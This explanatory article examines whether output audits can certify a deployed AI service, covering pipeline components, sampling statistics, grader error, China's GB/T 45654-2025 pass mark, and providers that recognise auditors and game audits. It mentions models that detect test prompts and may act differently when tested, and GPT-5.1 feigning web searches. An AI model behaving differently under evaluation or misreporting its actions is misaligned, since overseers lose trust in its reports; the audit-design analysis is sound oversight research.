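# Can output-based audits certify what a deployed AI system delivers?

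## What an audit certifies and what users receive

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against a standard or a claim about the system. Some auditors work for the company that built the system, while others work from outside, sometimes without the company's permission. Their methods range from reading code to interviewing users. One of the most typical methods for models is to study inputs and outputs (Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). The auditor sends in questions, collects the answers and looks for errors or bias. An audit that uses only this method is an output audit, also known as black-box testing.

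The model is only one part of the service that produces the answers, which also includes prompts, filters and routing rules. The operator can change any of these other parts after the audit, so a sound test may describe a service that users never receive.

After an audit ends, an issuer uses its results to publish a certificate stating that the system meets a named criterion. People who never saw the test rely on that certificate, perhaps for months. Monitoring is the continued observation of the system during that time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, recommends that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically once a key one fails. It also recommends combining periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, with automated checks on things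 that can change overnight, such as the configuration of a live service. None of this is settled practice. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reported that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit. What a provider must disclose after a change depends on the law in force.

### A certificate for a benefits assistant

Suppose a public benefits office puts an assistant in its app to answer claimants' questions. A contractor builds the assistant on a large language model that it rents from an AI developer. An auditor writes 1,000 prompts in the manner of real claimants, sends them in, and asks experienced caseworkers to grade the answers. An answer counts as seriously wrong if a claimant who followed it would lose money they are entitled to, or would break a reporting rule. The auditor then certifies that the assistant gives seriously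 wrong advice in at most 1% of its answers. (How few errors in 1,000 would justify that figure is a matter of sampling arithmetic.)

In this invented example, if the assistant handles 50,000 questions a month, it can give seriously wrong advice 500 times in that month and still comply.

### One request, from app to screen

A claimant types into the app that she has started a job working twelve hours a week and asks whether she must report it.

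The app usually sends her words along with the earlier conversation, the language setting and perhaps the benefit she receives. The operator places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that she does not see, in front of all this. The system prompt can differ between two routes to the same model. *System prompts*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and that updates to it do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Anthropic publishes only one version, which is for some chats with web search turned off. An auditor who tests Claude through the API is therefore not testing exactly what a person with the Claude app is using.

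An input filter checks the request and may handle it before it reaches any model. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a working system, similar to the benefits assistant, that answers questions about university policy. One component checks for prohibited types of question and returns a prewritten refusal when it finds one. Requests that pass go on to retrieval, where the system searches the operator's own documents and adds the results to the model's input. For the benefits office, those documents would be its rulebook, which it can replace without changing the model.

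Next, a router selects the model that will handle the request. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 (the safety document accompanying its release) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on factors including the type and complexity of the conversation. Once a user reached a usage limit, "mini" versions took over. Routing also happens at the network level. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes gateway settings that control which clients get which model version, and traffic-splitting rules that can move live users to another version without changing the original model file.

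The next component is the weights, the learned numbers that define a model. The contractor may have added an adapter, a small extra set of learned numbers that specialises the model for benefits law. An adapter fits only the exact base model it was trained on, and Cesarano and Monperrus warn that the behaviour with any other version is undefined. Engineers also often quantize the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. The quantized model keeps its old name but can lose accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning, which may well include working out whether someone's earnings fall below a threshold.

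A model's weights produce a list of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The system then draws tokens one at a time until the answer is complete. Decoding settings control how tokens are drawn. A higher "temperature" makes unlikely tokens appear more often, and the same question can get two different answers. These settings can also affect other properties of the text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the company's watermark, a hidden sign that an AI wrote it, when a request changes the sampling settings. An auditor also has to choose the reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning a model does before it replies. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where the vast majority of use takes place, and its capability tests at the highest.

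An output filter examines the draft, and the one in *Carolina Guide* corrects minor violations automatically and rejects an answer with a major one. Some filters act sooner, such as the classifiers in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which monitor the model's internal activations and can stop an unsafe answer halfway through. After filtering, ordinary software may translate the text, shorten it, attach links or convert it for display. On a phone, the last paragraph may be hidden behind a "read more" button. If that paragraph contained the deadline for reporting the new job, the claimant has received worse advice than the model produced.

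All of this together is the deployed system. A wrapper is any component around the model that changes its input, its internal state or its output, or that changes which model is used. A decoder, in the broad sense, is any step that turns what the model computes into what the user receives, so the app's own formatting counts as one.

Cesarano and Monperrus note that output filters alone can make a deployed system behave very differently from its model tested in isolation. Yet in a count by Rismani and colleagues, about 57% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite this count in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of audits that look at how AI components fit together, and point out that aerospace certifiers test the whole system for system-level faults.

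### Four claims behind one certificate

A reader of the benefits certificate could take it to support any of these claims:

1. The sampled answers met the criterion. The caseworkers found few enough serious errors among the 1,000 answers.
2. The tested system meets the criterion in general. It would do as well on questions that claimants really ask, including ones the auditor never thought of.
3. The service now running is the tested system.
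4. Every group of users receives that service.

The first statement is about the past. If the caseworkers graded well, it stays true whatever happens to the assistant afterwards, but it is not much use to a claimant without the other three.

Whether the result holds in general (claim 2) depends heavily on where the prompts came from. OpenAI built one of its safety benchmarks for GPT-5.6 around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To forecast ordinary use, it took past ChatGPT conversations, regenerated the last reply with the new model, and estimated that about 8.6 turns in every 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. The hard cases help find weaknesses and compare models, but certifying a limit such as "at most 1% of answers" requires a sample closer to the replayed conversations.

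It also matters whether the auditor tested the model alone or the whole deployed system. OpenAI ran that benchmark on the model without its system-level safeguards, and did the same for its successor, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states. This is a sensible way to learn about a model, and the safeguards presumably make the deployed service safer than the scores suggest. For benefits advice, however, they could easily make the service worse than the scores suggest. A filter that deletes anything resembling legal advice might delete the exception that made an answer correct.

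A general result also doesn't stay valid indefinitely. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists changes that occur after a system launches: the data shift, users adapt to the answers they get, and new uses appear. For example, when Parliament changes a benefit rate, an assistant identical to the one tested starts giving wrong figures.

Claim 3 is about identity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how to verify that the model version an auditor evaluated is the one in deployment. This is a practical worry because models change quickly. Anthropic's release notes record five new models in the seven weeks to November 9, 2026. On September 30, the company announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on November 30. If the contractor had built the benefits assistant on that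 model and called it through Anthropic's API, it would have had two months to move to different weights, regardless of any certificate.

Smaller changes can matter as much. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool write worse code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. It was one of three changes behind a run of complaints that spring. At first, neither Anthropic's own use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems, partly because staff were using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic was not trying to mislead an auditor, but a provider that wanted to could add a defeat device, a component that recognises test conditions and makes the product perform better under them.

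As for claim 4, services routinely treat users differently, mostly on purpose. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was making GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, the default for people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. OpenAI also applies tighter content rules to users it believes are under 18, and trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, and everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2. Differences can also be accidental. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, reports a bug that degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for a month, which most customers using the model would not have noticed.

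An average error rate can completely hide this kind of problem. Suppose the benefits assistant sends questions in Polish, which make up 5% of traffic, to a cheaper model. That model is seriously wrong 15% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the main model. The overall rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.94%, so the service is within its certified ceiling even though about one in seven answers to questions in Polish is seriously wrong.

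### Four bases for a certificate

A certifier can draw on four kinds of evidence, singly or in combination.

In an *output audit*, the auditor sends inputs to a system and judges it by its answers alone. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which sets out a test for services that resell access to language models, gives a typical specification in which the auditor can submit requests and observe responses but cannot see the weights, the token probabilities or other details of how the service runs. The auditor assesses the behaviour of the endpoint, the address that receives the requests.

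In a *pipeline inspection*, the auditor examines the code, configuration, logs and procedures that make up the deployed system. At the benefits office, that would mean the system prompt, the filter rules, the routing policy and the record of who changed what and when. The auditor can also talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none.

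When a provider grants weight access, the auditor can run, probe or modify the model itself, while an ordinary customer can only query it. Diakopoulos gives the example of checking whether fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) undermines the guardrails the developer trained into it. An auditor of the benefits assistant could also run the model without any filters to learn which errors come from the weights and which from the wrappers.

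In attestation, a piece of hardware produces a signed statement of which software, and possibly which weights, it has loaded. The signature usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that should keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Reuel and colleagues sketch a scheme in which, after an audit, the hardware issues a certificate for the exact pipeline evaluated and a public registry stores it. Users can later request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the registered one. In the benefits app, software could make that comparison for the claimant and warn her if the certificates did not match.

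## What a sample of outputs can show when the provider is honest

Even if the provider is honest and the auditor's questions pass through exactly the same service as everyone else's, the auditor sees only a sample of its answers and has to infer from them how the service answers all other questions.

### When every answer passes

If the caseworkers find no serious errors in the benefits assistant's 1,000 answers, its true error rate could still be above zero. If the assistant gets a fraction p of all questions seriously wrong, the probability of finding no serious errors in its answers to n independent, randomly drawn questions is (1 − p)^n. An assistant with an error rate of 0.1% would produce a clean sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time, so a clean sample is hardly evidence against that rate. With an error rate of 1%, a clean sample would occur about once in 23,000 attempts.

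The usual place to draw the line is the rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit, which is 0.299% for n = 1,000. For samples larger than about 30, it is close to 3/n, which drug-safety specialists call the rule of three. They use it to bound the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. An auditor who wants 99% confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the limit to about 0.46% for the same sample.

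Under the benefits certificate, at most 1% of answers may be seriously wrong. A sample of 299 answers with no serious errors would be enough to support that limit. A sample of 1,000 such answers would support a limit of 0.3%, which still allows 150 seriously wrong answers in a month with 50,000 questions.

The 95% means that an auditor who used this method on many services would set the limit too low for at most one in twenty of them. It is not the probability that this particular assistant is within its limit.

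### When some answers fail

With failures in the sample, the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that few failures, or fewer, is 5%. For 1,000 answers:

| Serious errors found | 95% upper limit | Errors a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 150 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 237 |
| 4 | 0.91% | 456 |
| 5 | 1.05% | 524 |
| 10 | 1.69% | 845 |

An auditor who found ten errors would be wrong to announce that the assistant meets a 1% ceiling. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a test that starts by assuming the failure rate is at or above the ceiling. The auditor certifies only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. By this standard, the benefits auditor can certify the assistant only if the sample contains four errors or fewer.

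An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the ceiling, would fail this test 56% of the time. A larger sample makes this less likely. With 5,000 prompts, the auditor could accept up to 38 errors, and the same assistant would pass more than 99% of the time.

The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits in which the auditor recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A "confidence sequence", which allows for continual checking, did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

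### Rare failures

Some behaviours are too rare to detect reliably in a sample of 1,000 requests. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that a hidden safeguard in one of its models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 has a 26% chance of including at least one affected request. For a 95% chance, an auditor needs about 10,000 requests. If the grader recognises only half of the affected answers, the detectable rate falls to 0.015% and the auditor needs about 20,000.

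Those requests must be drawn at random from all the service's traffic. Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so an auditor who sent 10,000 requests from its own account would very probably have found nothing. If the affected organisations sent only their proportionate share of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected.

Auditors can learn more from each prompt by estimating how likely it is to produce a bad answer, even when a single try produces a good one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They then fitted a line through the ten riskiest prompts, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the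 actual value. Forecasts like these are useful as warnings but too imprecise for a certificate that sets a numerical limit. Most of their experiments also relied on the model's token probabilities, which an outside auditor often cannot see. Without those probabilities, an auditor can estimate the risk by asking the same question many times.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure not yet seen in testing, including types that nobody has thought of. They tried the method on real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%.

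### Prompts from real use

All of this arithmetic assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the questions people really ask. The auditor of the benefits assistant instead wrote prompts in the style of real claimants, which may leave out things real claimants do, such as pasting in half a letter or asking about two benefits at once. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Even the second kind covers only questions similar to those in the test.

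In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of prompts matters when predicting whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common with a new model. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, replaying a random sample of past conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, which is barely better than chance.

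However, using real prompts did not guarantee a good estimate of the rate. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one type of misbehaviour 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the replay environment and the live service.

Models can also often recognise artificial prompts. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently when tested, even if nobody at the company intends it to.

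An auditor who knows exactly how the test mix differs from real traffic can correct for the difference. If questions in Polish make up 30% of the test but 5% of traffic, each failure in Polish should count for a sixth as much in the overall failure rate. This doesn't work for kinds of questions that the test leaves out.

### Questions that fail together

A thousand prompts can amount to fewer than a thousand independent trials. Suppose the auditor wrote 100 claimant situations and worded each in ten ways. If the assistant misapplies a rule, it may well get all ten wordings wrong. In the extreme case where the ten always pass or fail together, the auditor has run only 100 independent trials, and finding no failures supports an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%.

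Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a well-known reading test that asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, so the test is roughly as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Repeated answers to the same question don't count as new draws either, although averaging them reduces the noise in that question's score.

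### Errors by the grader

Caseworkers overlook things. If they catch only half of the serious errors and never raise a false alarm, a clean sample of 1,000 supports a limit of 0.6%. Large audits often use another AI model as the grader, and it can err in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of bad answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it lets through. The share of all answers it flags is then

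q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true failure rate gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Take a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and an assistant that is seriously wrong 1% of the time. The grader flags 1.79% of answers, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. Yet evaluations with AI graders typically report the raw figure without any confidence interval, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

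Feng and colleagues convert the ceiling in the same way, from 1% seriously wrong to 1.79% flagged. They then subtract a margin for chance, both in the main sample and in the smaller human-graded set used to measure the grader's accuracy. With c for the converted ceiling, a for the original one, s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, the margin at 95% confidence is

1.645 × √[c(1 − c)/n + a²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

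where n is the size of the main sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human-graded set. With 1,000 answers in the main sample, and 50 bad and 500 good ones in the other, the margin comes to about one percentage point. The auditor could certify the assistant only if the grader flagged at most seven answers in 1,000. But a flawless assistant would get about ten false flags! A grader that sounds respectable is thus close to useless for certifying a 1% ceiling on its own. Asking a caseworker to confirm each flag would remove the false alarms at little cost, though the missed errors would remain.

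A grader's accuracy can also depend on what it is grading. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three AI graders that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The graders recognised 84–88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% in the longest, though length may not be the only cause. Correction factors measured on short exchanges could therefore be badly wrong for long ones. In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a single correction for all of them was off by up to 24.5 percentage points. When people graded a random subset of the runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

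### Small groups and a changing service

In the earlier example, the assistant sent questions in Polish to a weaker model and was seriously wrong 0.94% of the time overall. The four-error rule would catch that assistant about 96% of the time because its average is close to the ceiling. The rule is more likely to miss errors concentrated in a smaller group. Suppose self-employed claimants with a disability ask 1% of the questions and get a seriously wrong answer 20% of the time, while everyone else gets one 0.1% of the time. The overall rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.3%, and the assistant would pass about four times in five.

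A random sample of 1,000 contains about ten questions from this group. Even if all ten answers were correct, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be 26%. Certifying a 1% ceiling for these claimants takes 299 answers to their own questions, all correct, and a random sample would need about 30,000 prompts to include that many. Sampling the group deliberately and reporting its result separately takes far fewer prompts.

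A limit calculated from tests in March also applies only to March, because the rates can change during a deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this variation.

### China's 90% pass mark

Under a Chinese national standard, generative AI services are passed on a sample of their answers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025, and supports the registration of services offered to the public. Its assessment method calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, from inciting subversion of state power to disclosing trade secrets. People check the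 answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions, and software checks at least 1,000 as well. The service passes if at least 90% of the answers in each check are free of all 31 risks.

The pass mark includes no margin for chance. If we treat the questions as random draws from a large pool of similar ones, a service that fails exactly 10% of that pool passes a check of 1,000 about 53% of the time, and one that fails 11% passes about one time in six. A service that passes with exactly 100 failures has a 95% upper limit of 11.7% on its failure rate. To show a failure rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the assessor could accept at most 84 failures.

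There is also no separate pass mark for each type of risk. Seven of the 31 types concern the rights of other people, including privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health. The bank needs only 20 questions on each, or 140 in a bank of 2,000. A service could fail all 140, do well on the rest, and pass with about 93%.

A second pair of tests measures refusals, with at least 300 questions in each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of those it should answer. A model that barely passes the first test, with 15 improper answers in 300, could be answering up to 7.6% of all the questions it should refuse.

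These percentages don't predict what ordinary users will see, because the questions concentrate on risky subjects and the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. A service with good filters might do much better in practice. The standard partly addresses change by requiring providers to have a process for reassessing the service after important model updates, and its assessment method includes updating the question bank at least monthly.

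### Testing without the provider's secrets

Despite these caveats, output testing measures what users care about. If a prompt, a filter and a model each work well alone but give bad advice together, the bad advice appears in the answers even if no document records the fault. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, a misbehaviour nobody had been tracking. Their automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release.

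Outsiders can run these tests too, because the provider doesn't have to hand over its weights or system prompt. But they usually lack realistic prompts, because labs generally cannot share private conversations, as OpenAI points out. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection made in 2023 and 2024. Estimates of misbehaviour rates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly showed which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is weak but better than chance. Anyone can repeat this test on any company's model.

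If two other groups each gave the benefits assistant 1,000 new prompts and also found no serious errors, combining the results would lower the upper limit on the rate of serious errors from 0.3% to 0.1%, as long as all three groups had tested the same service.

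## Audits of a provider that can recognise the auditor

A provider that expects an audit might give the auditor better answers than its users get. In *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, a doctoral thesis on deceptive model providers, Godinot calls an audit manipulated if the auditor and a user would see different outputs for at least one input. This definition assumes that the system always gives the same output for the same input. The benefits assistant may word its advice differently each time, so a single difference does not prove manipulation, and the auditor has to compare how often auditors and users get each kind of answer.

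Providers have several reasons to treat an auditor differently from their users. Good audit results help a provider's reputation, and bad ones can lead to fines. Some goals also conflict. For example, if making a model fairer also makes it less accurate, a provider could show the fairer version to the auditor and the more accurate one to its users.

### Three premises

The case against relying on an output audit of such a provider rests on three premises:

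1. The provider can tell the auditor's queries from ordinary ones.
2. It can answer them differently.
3. The auditor has no other evidence about what users receive.

If all three conditions hold, the audit describes only the audit interface, not the service. This is true even if the provider is honest, because the auditor cannot show that it is.

Providers can often recognise the auditor because of how audits are set up. Current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). Platforms also often give auditors a dedicated interface, so every query there comes from an auditor.

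Even without an announcement, the content of a query can reveal the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads it found. This doesn't strictly fit Godinot's definition, since Meta deleted the ads for everyone, but the regulators could no longer learn much about the rest of Meta's advertising from their searches.

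There is little technical doubt about the second premise, because ordinary services already route requests by account and plan. There are also documented gaps between what evaluators and users saw. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to please human voters on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by user preference, but released a different version. Researchers found that TikTok's research interface lacked some videos on its website and greatly understated engagement. Godinot lists these cases without claiming that anyone intended to deceive, and the TikTok gaps could be bugs.

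How hard it is to pass an audit by treating the auditor differently depends on the criterion. If caseworkers grade each piece of advice separately, the provider only needs to give the auditor good advice. If the auditor compares two groups, the provider has to coordinate its answers across many queries. This is easier when all the queries arrive at once, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume as a worst case for the auditor.

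The third premise matters most, because without other evidence the auditor cannot check the provider's honesty. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with a single interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the pass mark. A test that no set of answers could pass would be useless, because every provider would fail it. If some set of answers would pass, a provider that knows the test can return that set, so the auditor cannot tell it from an honest provider whose system really behaves that way.

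Making more queries doesn't necessarily help an auditor detect substituted responses. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small yes/no classifiers and simulated a provider that sometimes returned the classifier's response to a different input. They then trained detectors to spot these responses. Detectors that saw only the yes/no answers did no better than chance, even with up to 1,400 queries per classifier. Adding the classifier's raw scores and internal activations raised the average detection score from 0.50 to about 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

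A yes-or-no answer carries very little information, but a paragraph of benefits advice might reveal more. In a separate experiment, detectors that read only the text scored between 0.78 and 0.91 at identifying lies told by language models, although an answer from the wrong model may contain no lie.

### Two worlds with the same record

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, work out how often an auditor must be wrong when the provider can recognise it. They compare a safe world, where claimants get the same quality of advice as the auditor, with a harmful one, where claimants get much worse advice. Each possible audit record is as likely in one world as in the other.

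The auditor follows some rule that turns the record into a decision to certify, refuse or abstain. The rule can include coin flips. Since its input has the same distribution in both worlds, so do its decisions. Let p be the probability of certifying, q the probability of refusing and r the probability of abstaining. Certifying is the wrong decision in the harmful world, so the error rate there is p. Refusing is the wrong decision in the safe world, so the error rate there is q. The three probabilities add up to 1, so p + q = 1 − r, and the larger of p and q must be at least

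(1 − r) / 2

If the auditor abstains 20% of the time, p and q add up to 80%, so the error rate is at least 40% in one of the two worlds. For example, an auditor who certifies whenever she doesn't abstain is never wrong in the safe world but is wrong 80% of the time in the harmful one. To keep both error rates at or below 5%, an auditor would have to abstain at least 90% of the time.

The number of queries doesn't appear in this formula, so a million prompts are no better than a thousand if both worlds would produce the same record. Behera and Payal present the theorem as a standard statistical argument applied to audits, not as a new principle. The theorem doesn't show how likely the harmful world is. An auditor might have good reasons to trust a particular provider, but those reasons would have to come from outside the record.

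This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Behera and Payal give the example of a hospital that tests a rule for granting on-call clinicians temporary permission to export records. The test finds no violations. Every permission may expire before the next shift, or a separately configured program may keep renewing some of them. The test record doesn't show which is true, because it contains no trace of such a program.

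Simulations of 272 pairs of deployments illustrate the theorem. In these, software agents changed access rules, schedules or the use of shared servers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful deployment, with identical audit records over 50 rounds. Nine decision rules, some statistically sophisticated, made the same decisions for both deployments in every pair. The theorem guarantees this, so the result only confirms that no information leaked into the records.

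The more informative experiment added data collected after deployment. A monitoring program received reports of whether people in each group had come to harm. It approved an update only if the upper confidence limit on the harm rate was at most 15% for every group, and stopped it if any group's lower limit was above 15%. After 1,000 observations, the program had stopped 63% of the harmful updates but had approved none of the safe ones. After 5,000, it had decided all 272 pairs correctly.

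Behera and Payal tried 18 settings that varied the gap around the 15% threshold, the size of the affected group and the share of outcomes that the monitor could observe. In 14 of them, 20,000 observations were too few to separate safe from harmful updates reliably. A less conservative statistical method still left nine unresolved. If the affected group makes up 2% of cases and half of the outcomes go unobserved, 20,000 attempted observations yield only about 200 observed outcomes from that group. An ordinary 95% interval around a 15% harm rate would extend about five percentage points either way.

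The monitor also relies on honest reporting, and on outcomes going missing for reasons unrelated to harm. It cannot detect when those reasons are related to harm. If claimants who lose their benefits also stop using the app, its estimate of harm will be too low.

### How few changed answers can hide a disparity

Much of the theory of manipulated audits is about fairness, and in particular about demographic parity. A system satisfies demographic parity if two groups receive the favourable outcome equally often. The gap is

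d = P(favourable outcome | group 1) − P(favourable outcome | group 0)

Suppose the benefits office also uses a model to decide whether to pay a claim at once or hold it for a manual check. If the model pays 70% of men's claims at once and 55% of women's, the gap is 15 percentage points. Demographic parity compares these two rates and ignores whether the decisions were correct, which is why Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) consider it the easiest fairness measure to manipulate.

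Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate how many answers a provider would have to change. If ε is the largest gap the auditor tolerates and n_min is the number of queries from the smaller group, the provider must change at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. The derivation takes one step. Changing one answer in a group of 200 moves that group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, and leaves the other group's rate alone. In an audit of 400 claims, half from each group, a provider with a 15-point gap and a 5-point tolerance would have to change at least 20 answers. If the smaller group had only 40 claims in the audit, four would be enough.

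In the paper's example, a provider can hide a gap that is one point over the tolerance by changing two answers out of 400. But an auditor with 400 claims couldn't reliably measure a one-point difference. If the model pays about half of all claims immediately, the sampling error on the gap is about ten points either way. Reducing that error to one point takes about 38,000 claims, and the provider would then have to change about 190 answers, which is still only 0.5% of the total.

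An auditor can catch such changes by including queries whose normal answers she already knows, perhaps because she has put them to the public service as an ordinary user. If the audit interface returns a different answer to any of them, something is wrong. With k known-answer queries in an audit of n, the probability of catching at least one of m changed answers is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is now the probability that the provider fails to recognise a known-answer query as a trap. For an audit of 400 queries with q = 0.8, this gives:

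| Known-answer queries | 2 answers changed | 4 changed | 20 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 20 | 8% | 15% | 56% |
| 50 | 18% | 33% | 87% |

An auditor would need 748 known-answer queries to have a 95% chance of catching two changed answers, which is more queries than the whole audit contains. In an audit of 38,000 queries, the share of changed answers is the same, so the auditor would still need about 748. That is much more realistic because it is only about 2% of the audit.

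Godinot and colleagues (2026) applied both formulas to models trained on real data, with a provider that hides half of its disparity. For a model predicting whether US defendants would reoffend, the provider had to change 39 of 1,389 answers to hide half of the racial gap, and 50 known-answer queries would catch it 68% of the time. For a hate-speech classifier with a small gap between language groups, seven changes out of 18,225 were enough, and the same number of known-answer queries would catch them 1.5% of the time. Small disparities in small groups are the hardest to protect. (The same paper proposes a cryptographic protocol that hides the audit queries in a larger set, forcing the provider to change more answers.)

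### Queries from ordinary accounts

The most direct remedy is to stop the provider from recognising auditors. An auditor can send unannounced queries through ordinary accounts, spread them out over time and use questions that real claimants have asked, since artificial ones are easy to recognise.

A system that should fail an audit can still pass if the auditor disguises only some of the queries. Suppose the benefits assistant gives seriously wrong advice 3% of the time, but the provider recognises 90% of the auditor's queries and answers those perfectly. The auditor will see an error rate of about 0.3%. If the audit uses 1,000 queries and allows at most four errors, the assistant would pass about four times in five, whereas it would almost never pass if the provider recognised none of the queries.

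A clean sample of 1,000 queries gives an upper limit of 0.3%. If the provider might recognise a share *a* of the queries, that limit rises to roughly 0.3% / (1 − *a*). This is 0.6% if *a* is one half and 3% if it is nine-tenths, but the auditor rarely knows *a*.

### Holding the provider to its answers

Another approach is to assume that the provider knows who the auditor is and try to limit how the provider can use that knowledge. Yan and Zhang introduced a framework for this in 2022, called manipulation-proof auditing, in which the provider answers honestly during the audit but may switch models afterwards. The new model has to repeat every answer in the audit record, because the auditor could ask the same questions again. The auditor therefore looks for a set of queries for which any two models that agree with the record should have nearly the same demographic parity gap.

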